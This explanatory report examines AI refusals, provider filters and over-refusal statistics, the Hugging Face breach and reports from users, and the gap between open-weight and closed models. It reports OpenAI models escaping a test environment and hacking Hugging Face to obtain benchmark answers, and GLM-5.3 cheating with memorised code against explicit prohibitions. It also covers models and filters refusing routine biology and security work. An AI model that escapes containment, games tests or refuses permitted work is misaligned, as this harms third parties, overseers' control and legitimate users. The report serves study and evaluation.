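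All four models are old by current standards, but their results show that the trade-off between safety and refusing harmless requests is not fixed. Compared with R1, o1 had a risk score 56 points lower and refused only about 5 more harmless requests in every hundred. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about four times as many harmless requests as o1, but its risk score was less than 8 points lower. A model can avoid most of the harm with few extra refusals, but further caution may add many more refusals for each improvement in safety.

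### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched an index that applies this approach to current models. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the index's five tests. Four adapt public evaluations, including FORTRESS and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and checks whether models still refuse when prompts use common techniques for getting round refusals.

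The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones of the same type, and gives more weight to the refusal rate. Artificial Analysis justifies this weighting by the seriousness of the harms covered, which include offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It chose harms that almost everyone condemns and left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. The index therefore can't be used to assess Hartford's complaint that ChatGPT's answers reflected one country's culture and politics.

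Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services apply. It runs open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers. It aims to simulate what a determined person could do with each model, and such a person would not install a classifier on one they downloaded.

This choice affects both halves of the score, because a filter can help a closed model by blocking harmful requests that the model would have answered, and can hurt it by blocking harmless ones. Neither effect applies to an open-weight model. The comparison is fair for someone assessing misuse, but it can mislead a hospital that plans to run an open model behind its own filter. It also can't isolate the effect of safety training on closed models, although Artificial Analysis does distinguish refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's interface.

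The list of risks behind the index came from a partnership with NVIDIA and Microsoft. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA released the list as part of a suite for testing and improving open-weight models, with Hugging Face and Reflection among the contributors. These companies have a commercial interest in showing that open models can be both safe and useful. That is a reason to look at the two rates separately as well as at the index, though it doesn't invalidate the scores.

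### Refusals by the model and blocks by the provider

*BioSecBench-Refusal* shows how much the distinction between a model's refusals and a provider's blocks can matter. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, on work in microbiology, virology, plant biology and related fields. Some tasks are routine and others imitate misuse. The researchers record a "model refusal" when the agent itself declines, and an "API refusal" when the provider's filter blocks the work. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which other programs use a model.)

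For most combinations of model and agent software, filters caused more refusals than models did. The filter GPT-5.5's provider uses blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Even if that 4% is a share of all the tasks, the model declined less than 7% of those that got past the filter.

The score formula counts each refusal as a failure. The filter and the model refused at least 42% of the routine tasks, so GPT-5.5 could complete at most 58% of them even if it never made a mistake. If it were 90% accurate on the tasks it attempted, it would score about 52% (0.58 × 0.9). A biologist would get more use from a less able model that was 60% accurate and refused nothing. Without the filter, GPT-5.5 could complete up to about 93% of the tasks, provided it declined the tasks the filter had blocked at the same rate as the others.

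That last assumption may be too generous. The model never processes requests that the filter blocks, and it might have declined some of them itself. If so, 4% understates how often the model would refuse without the filter.

The result supports the claim that restrictions make closed models less useful, at least in biology, but not the claim that safety training makes them less capable. The main obstacle was outside the model, and OpenAI could remove most of it without retraining GPT-5.5.

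Filters tend to block many harmless requests because harmful ones are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches it but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it will block one harmful request and about 50 harmless ones, so 98% of its blocks will be mistakes. A developer can reduce these mistakes by raising the classifier's threshold for blocking, but it will then miss more harmful requests. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier for Fable 5 reroutes far fewer requests, though some of those it no longer reroutes may be harmful.

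Screening also takes computing power, because another program has to read the requests and often the answers. A classifier that does a twentieth as much computation per word as the main model, and reads all the same words, adds about 5% to the computing bill. A larger classifier might make fewer mistakes, but every customer would pay for it, even those whose requests it never blocks.

### Answers between compliance and refusal

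Most of these tests class each answer as either a refusal or compliance, but a model can also give part of what the user wants. Someone who asks how a nerve agent affects the body could get an explanation of the symptoms and treatment without instructions for making the agent. OpenAI calls such answers "safe completions" and has trained its models to give them since GPT-5. This training focuses on whether the answer is safe, whereas older methods focused mainly on whether the request was acceptable.

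Partial answers make over-refusal harder to count. A program that searches for stock phrases may count a reply as a refusal because it contains "I can't give you the recipe", even if two useful pages on treatment follow. This understates the model's usefulness. The program may also count a long reply that avoids the question as an answer, which overstates the model's usefulness.

Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may respond well at first and then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

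Testing harmless requests with single prompts can also overstate or understate the effect of refusals. A nurse whose question about overdoses is refused can explain why she is asking and may then get an answer, so a single-prompt test would overstate how much the refusal hindered her. An agent working alone may have nobody to explain, so a refusal rate that hardly troubles a chat user can make the agent unreliable. If each step of a 50-step task has a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, and any block ends the task, the agent will finish only about 61% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50).

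### Refusals in tests of ability

Refusals can also distort tests designed to measure something else. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models on hacking and biology. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete one of the hacking benchmarks.

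An evaluator has no good way to score Claude on a benchmark when it refuses some of the questions. Counting refusals as failures would understate Claude's ability and its lead over GLM-5.2. Leaving them out would mean comparing the two models on different questions, and Claude may well have declined the harder or more dangerous ones. To measure what Claude can do, the evaluator would need a helpful-only version from Anthropic.

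GLM-5.2's scores are easier to interpret because each failure reflects something the model could not do. The same is true of its successor, GLM-5.3, which the security company Irregular tested on 13 simulated attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model refused none of them. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and failed the other ten.

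Even without refusals, a score can be a poor measure of skill. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that evaluators had planted in open-source code. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, so it may have found the flaws by comparing the altered code with the original. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when the researchers explicitly prohibited it. Hartford wanted a program on his own computer to do what he asks, but a model that never refuses may still fail to follow instructions.

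The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares Beam with 12 open models, handles refusals more carefully in one of its biology tests. A separate AI model decides whether each response is a refusal, regardless of whether it is correct. The report then gives the refusal rate and the accuracy on the remaining responses. Readers can multiply that accuracy by the share of questions answered to get the score a user would see, or use the accuracy alone to judge the model's knowledge. For an open-weight model, the accuracy alone matters more to someone worried about weapons, because a determined user can train the refusals out.

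The evaluators also gave each model three attempts at every question, which can help distinguish consistent refusals from erratic ones. Either pattern can produce a refusal rate of 50%. If a model refuses half the time at random, a user who asks a question three times has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one answer. If it always refuses the same half of the questions, asking those questions again will never get an answer.

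Some refusals have nothing to do with safety. In OpenAI's tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact), Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models could detect their own uncertainty, but said the refusals limited their usefulness. If refusals count as failures, a model that declines 70% of the questions can score no more than 30%.

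Whether a model should lose marks for declining to answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose one model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 27 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 45 right. The second scores higher if only correct answers count, but if each wrong answer loses a point, the first scores 24 and the second −10. Someone looking up film trivia might prefer the second model, and a pharmacist would be wise to choose the first. An evaluator who treats all refusals as censorship would penalize the first model for declining questions it could not answer reliably.

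### Scores "with fallback"

In published scores of Claude models, "with fallback" means that a less restricted Claude model answered the requests that the main model's safeguards stopped. The score therefore measures the two models together. It is a reasonable guide for customers whose software switches models in the same way, but too high for those who would receive a refusal.

Fallback costs a user

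loss = share of requests rerouted × (main model's accuracy − substitute's accuracy)

with both accuracies measured on the rerouted requests. If the substitute would do equally well on them, the user loses nothing, however often the filter acts. If 40% of requests go to a substitute that is 10 points less accurate, the overall score falls by 4 points.

Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond also show how well its substitute, the older Claude Opus 4.8, did on the questions that the filter stopped Fable 5 from answering. Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.62% of all the questions in the test, and Fable 5 refused at most 44.44%, so Opus 4.8 answered at least about 85% of the refused questions correctly.

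## Reports from users: blocked work and models said to have got worse

Users' reports describe some of the effects of refusals on people's work, which refusal rates don't measure. Some users describe a particular job that a closed model or its filter blocked. Others complain that a model they rely on has got worse, which could be due to new restrictions or to something else.

### The attack on Hugging Face

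In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and the agent then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The log of the agent's actions contained more than 17,000 events. The security team wanted language models to read the log, work out the sequence of events and separate real damage from decoys.

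The team first sent the material, which included real attack commands and malicious code, to leading closed models through their commercial interfaces. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Using its own machines also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

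Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. It reported the problem to the providers, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter, saying that in the middle of an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Forlini notes that his business depends on open models and that he has opposed policies to restrict them.

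On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker had been its own models. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to a hacking benchmark. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left out its usual classifiers to measure the most they could do.

Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, used the case to argue for open models in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. He wrote that a closed model had launched the attack, that guardrails had stopped other closed models from helping with the defence, and that the defence had then succeeded with an open model. He is right about the defence, but the attack is poor evidence against guardrails because OpenAI had switched off many of them.

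The closed models very probably had the ability to analyse the log, since the attack showed that models could find unknown flaws and combine them into a break-in. The restriction made them useless for this job but did not reduce that ability.

Hugging Face does not name the closed models it tried, or say how many requests it sent or whether it tried rewording them. It also did not compare GLM-5.2's analysis with one by an unrestricted closed model. The delay may have been short, since the team had an alternative model and the machines to run it on. A reader commented under the disclosure that a smaller company might have had neither.

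### How the providers responded

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved defenders use its models with fewer restrictions, and encouraged others to apply. It did not announce looser filters for users outside the programme. OpenAI said Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies' teams made contact.

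Reuters asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their safeguards were hindering security work. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI referred to its blog post and Anthropic did not immediately reply. One reason for the companies' caution, according to the article, is that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into helping by posing as defenders.

The companies had also been under pressure from the US government. Forlini reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving reports of a way around Fable's guardrails on hacking. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its guardrails. Fear of another such order could lead a company to accept many false alarms from its safeguards.

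David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, drew the opposite lesson from the Hugging Face case. He wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Like Sernau's argument in the Google memo, his argument applies only to tasks that a free model can do. GLM-5.2 could analyse this attack, but that does not mean it could have carried it out.

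### Other reports from security work

Mari DeGrazia, who teaches digital forensics at the SANS Institute, argues in *When Frontier Models Say No* that commercial providers design their limits for the average user, not for analysts working through huge logs. Her course is about running open-weight models locally, so she has a stake in the argument, but she does not recommend using only those. She thinks the leading closed models are usually the best available. She also gives privacy and cost as reasons to run a model locally, and both would still apply if closed models stopped refusing requests.

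LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* collects the experiences of people who reverse-engineer malware. It reports that recent versions of Claude Opus seem increasingly restrictive about this work. An analyst at Open Analysis Labs tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a piece of malware and said it made his team wonder why they were paying Anthropic.

Another analyst, Anna Pham of the security company Huntress, gave the same task to K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude was faster, but K3 used its software tools less than half as often and found a technical marker that Claude missed. This comparison does not support the complaint about guardrails, because Claude did the work and could have missed the marker even if neither model had restrictions.

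### A biology question that Claude Opus 5.5 refused

Biologists have reported similar trouble, which is consistent with a test in which GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine biology tasks. In September 2026 the biology researcher Bede Constantinides and his colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked six models the same question. They published the full prompt and the grades in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026).

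The question was about preparing clinical samples. Laboratories can look for an infection by sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample, but most of it may be human. Saponin, a soap-like substance from plants, bursts the human cells, and an enzyme called DNase then destroys the DNA that spills out, leaving more of the microbes' DNA to sequence. Quick asked the models to research how saponin acts on the cells and why the method works best in very salty conditions. He chose the question partly because little has been published on it and the mechanism is counterintuitive.

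Each model could search for papers and read them. Quick graded the reports himself. Every model in the table except Claude is open-weight. "Effort" is a setting for how long the model reasons.

| Model | Effort | Grade | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | max | 85% | $0.99 | 27 min 0 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | max | 85% | $0.05 | 3 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | 75% | $2.15 | 7 min 22 s |
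| Kimi K3 | high | 75% | $0.61 | 19 min 9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | max | 75% | $0.36 | 4 min 34 s |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 70% | $0.30 | 9 min 10 s |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | high | 70% | $0.07 | 14 min 7 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 60% | $0.04 | 4 min 1 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | high | refused | $0.02 | – |

Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered the same question about as well as most of the open models, so the refusal reflects a change in Anthropic's safeguards rather than a lack of ability in Claude models. According to a notice from Opus 5.5 that Constantinides quotes, the model has stronger safeguards because it is more capable, and these can sometimes flag biology-related work.

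The grades are much weaker evidence about which model is best. They come from one prompt and one grader, and the researchers do not report that Quick graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Raising the effort setting added 25 points to the grade of DeepSeek's model, more than the gap between Opus 5 and any open model. No open model beat Opus 5 at the "high" setting, the only one at which the researchers tried Claude. Only DeepSeek's model at maximum effort fits their conclusion that open models gave answers at the level of Opus in less time and for a few pennies. GLM-5.3 matched Opus 5 in less time but cost 36 cents, and Kimi K3 took far longer.

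Constantinides also complains that Claude's safeguards are erratic. In a single week, he writes, Claude Opus refused to answer test questions about the structure of DNA and the meaning of "k-mer" (a stretch of DNA that is k letters long), but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. An unpredictable filter is harder to work around than a strict one because a researcher cannot tell in advance which jobs will need a different model.

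### Why complaints cannot give a rate

Cases like these show that restrictions hinder people who work with attack code or pathogens for legitimate reasons. Their requests contain the same material as a criminal's would. Tests of refusals also show the effect in the same subjects.

The cases can't show how common the problem is. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day. If its filter wrongly blocks one request in 10,000, it makes 1,000 such errors a day, compared with 100,000 if it wrongly blocks one in 100. A few dozen angry posts a week would be consistent with either rate, and people rarely post about ordinary questions that a chatbot answered.

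Publicity also depends on who complains. Hugging Face's blocked requests became international news because the company was under attack from an AI agent and turned to a Chinese model for help. The same block at a small firm might have gone unreported. This affects the biology comparison somewhat less, because the researchers were already discussing Opus 5's answer to a difficult question before they compared the models. But one refused question can't show whether Opus 5.5 refuses 1% of a biologist's requests or half of them.

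### The 2023 complaint that ChatGPT was getting worse

By mid-2023 many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March, though OpenAI denied it. In July a study seemed to prove the users right. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, telling them to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

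All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The March version often listed possible divisors but answered without checking any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and differed only in their default answer.

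Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and other tests. The table gives GPT-4's results.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers, told to think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers, without that instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Programs that passed as written | 52% | 10% |
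| Programs that passed once extra text was removed | 52% | 70% |
| Medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

If the scores on primes stayed the same in the mixed test, the June version got nearly all the composites right, which fits a model that always answers "no". The March version must have got about 70% of them right, so it did somewhat better than guessing "prime" every time. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with factors below 30, and the March version may have recognised easier ones.

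The programming result also changes if formatting is ignored. Chen and colleagues had asked for only the code, but the June version wrapped it in the punctuation that chat programs use to display code neatly, which stopped it from running as written. Once they removed the extra text, more of the June version's programs passed the tests than the March version's.

The result for happy numbers is harder to dismiss. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. The number 7 is happy because it leads to 49, 97, 130, 10 and then 1. Asking the March version to think step by step raised its accuracy by 56.6 points, but raised the June version's by only 3.2. The June version also mostly failed to follow the instruction on the prime-number test, where the average reply fell from 821 characters in March to about four in June.

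Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour. They hold that a model acquires its abilities in the original training, which developers do once, while later tuning changes how readily it uses them. A different prompt might therefore have restored the June version's reasoning. Chen and colleagues did not report looking for such a prompt, so their results show that the model stopped using a method, but not whether it still could. Narayanan and Kapoor's general rule may be too strong, since tuning on short refusals has severely lowered other models' scores, and researchers have not established how much of that drop was lost ability.

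They accept that users suffered. A programmer whose product stops working gains little from knowing that the model could still do the task with the right prompt. They also mention a common explanation for the complaints, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the longer they use it.

The study gives little support to the idea that safety training was responsible. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June, and Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. But OpenAI may have changed many other things between the two versions, and the comparison can't separate their effects. GPT-3.5 answered more sensitive questions and scored much higher on the 500 primes, but a change in the default guess produced both models' prime-number results, so the higher score isn't evidence that fewer refusals improved its mathematics.

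### Complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026

The developer disclosed real causes for two later waves of complaints. In August 2025 users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced this to three faults in the systems that run the model. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

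The second wave concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that customers were cancelling subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identified three causes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
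- From 26 March a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so Claude forgot why it was doing what it was doing. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

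None of the six causes was a safety restriction. The lower effort setting was a deliberate trade of quality for speed, and the others were faults or side effects. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems" but that the models had not caused them. Programmers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

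These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, and outsiders cannot fully check them. They are easier to believe, however, because they reflect poorly on the company. In both years, users noticed changes that Anthropic's tests at first failed to reproduce, but users could not tell whether the cause was a stricter filter, a lower effort setting or a misdirected request.

### Monitoring models from outside

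Independent researchers have started to check for such changes regularly. *GardenBench* (2026) presents a small set of tests cheap enough to run every day. During a trial in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's performance dipped slightly from 26 to 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests a link, but a slight dip is hard to distinguish from the normal day-to-day variation in scores on a small test.

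Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use a far more sensitive method. They send a model the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities it assigns to the likeliest next tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers repeat the request and average the results for each token. They then compare two dates using

S = (1 / n) × sum over n tokens of |average on first date − average on second date|

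If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 on one date and −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 on another, the differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and S, their average, is 0.2. To test whether chance could explain a difference this large, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the answers from both dates into two random groups and count how often S is at least as large. In their experiments, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeating 100 algebra questions.

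They monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and detected 37 changes. The method cannot identify the cause of a change or show whether the answers got better or worse. It also works only where a provider reveals the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, 23% of the services they could reach did so.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the services belonged to companies that host open-weight models, so this does not mean that open models change more often than closed ones. But it does show that an open-weight model can change unannounced if someone else runs it. Users who want a model that stays the same have to run their own copy, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

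## The capability gap between open and closed models

In most broad comparisons, the best open-weight model is three to eight months behind the best closed one. If restrictions seriously handicapped closed models, less restricted open models should have overtaken them by now, or should do better when both have similar resources. The second prediction is harder to test, because the leading open models come from Chinese companies with much less computing power than their American rivals.

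### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models were three months behind closed models on average, using data from January 2023 onwards. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and calculated

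lag = that day − last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better

ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous enough that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, could count as level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old and scored 153.5. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

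The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. Its later tests of particular skills found longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. These tests cover much less than the ECI, so they don't show that the overall gap has widened.

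### Government tests of Chinese models

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models on hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

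The institute also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than the headline range. Refusals did not hold either model back much. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but it complied when the request was repeated a few times.

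The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests more subjects. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and fits them to the results with

chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ is the function that turned differences in reward into probabilities in InstructGPT's training. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

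CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag, with GLM-5.2 matching the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall and the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on hacking. Some scores from the assessment are below, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
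| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws in a browser engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matches closed models on mathematics and science questions but is far behind them on PortBench and ExploitBench, which require long pieces of work. Someone who used it only for exam questions could reasonably conclude that the gap had closed.

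CAISI ran these ability tests on versions of the closed models with their external filters switched off but their refusal training left in place. Their lead therefore reflects any harm that safety training did to their performance, but not the harm that filters do to users. They led even though GLM-5.2 also had no filter and had refused none of the hacking tasks SaferAI gave it.

UK AISI and CAISI used the same arrangement in July to jointly test a newer open model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's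 safeguards did not stop it from attempting the work, so its lower scores were due to a lack of skill.

### Scores on the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis combines its own tests into an Intelligence Index. The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the September scores from a company post reproduced by the newsletter The Code, and the November scores from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

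| 2026 | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 44 | 9 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

The gap appears to have tripled, but Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index over the same period. Such changes can widen the gap between the same two models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, but in September, on a revised index, they were six points apart. New closed models account for some of the wider gap in November, and new tests probably account for some as well.

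A gap in points is also a poor measure of how many months open models trail closed ones. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used an earlier version of the index to estimate this lag by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, while Fable 5 already had 60.

Small open models have not caught up on the index. In November, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and can run on a powerful home computer, scored 20, while Fable 5.2 scored 65. Small models do improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the leading models from no more than a year earlier, but the leading models had also improved by then.

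### Two results that favour open models

Bloomberg Intelligence reported a much smaller gap in October 2026. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The report describes this as a 3% gap, down from 15% earlier in the year. The gap is larger when measured by errors, because DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 compared with 16.6). Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

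In November the Israeli company A Security had seven models search for flaws it had planted in web applications built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, and the other closed models found fewer. No model could have memorised the answers, which makes this a better test than many public benchmarks. But each application had only 14 flaws, so 93% is 13 flaws and 86% is 12. The test included no Anthropic model, and all the models worked inside A Security's own software. The article doesn't say whether refusals or filters lowered the closed models' scores, so the results may reflect restrictions as well as skill.

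### Differences other than restrictions

Computing power is the largest known difference between the developers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, a figure it marks as speculative, and that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 ECI points lower.

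Advocates of open models can't safely conclude that GPT-5 must have wasted much of its ability, because training methods improve with time and later developers can copy earlier discoveries. Distillation may also have transferred some of the benefit of American computing power to Chinese models. The training data differ too, and outsiders can't compare them because the leading developers on both sides keep most of their data secret.

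Epoch's scores also allow comparisons between companies with more similar resources. Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus as a closed model at the end of March 2026, and it scored 149.1. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1, released a week later, scored 149.9. If closed models lead because they are closed, Alibaba's should have scored higher. The American lead more likely comes from money, chips and experience.

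Release dates can also make a closed developer's technical lead look smaller than it is, because the developer may delay a model for safety testing or withhold it. Suppose a closed developer tests a finished model for three months before releasing it and an open developer waits one month. If the open model comes out four months after an equally capable closed one, its developer finished training six months later. Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.1% on PortBench in CAISI's tests, above every other model, but most customers could not use it.

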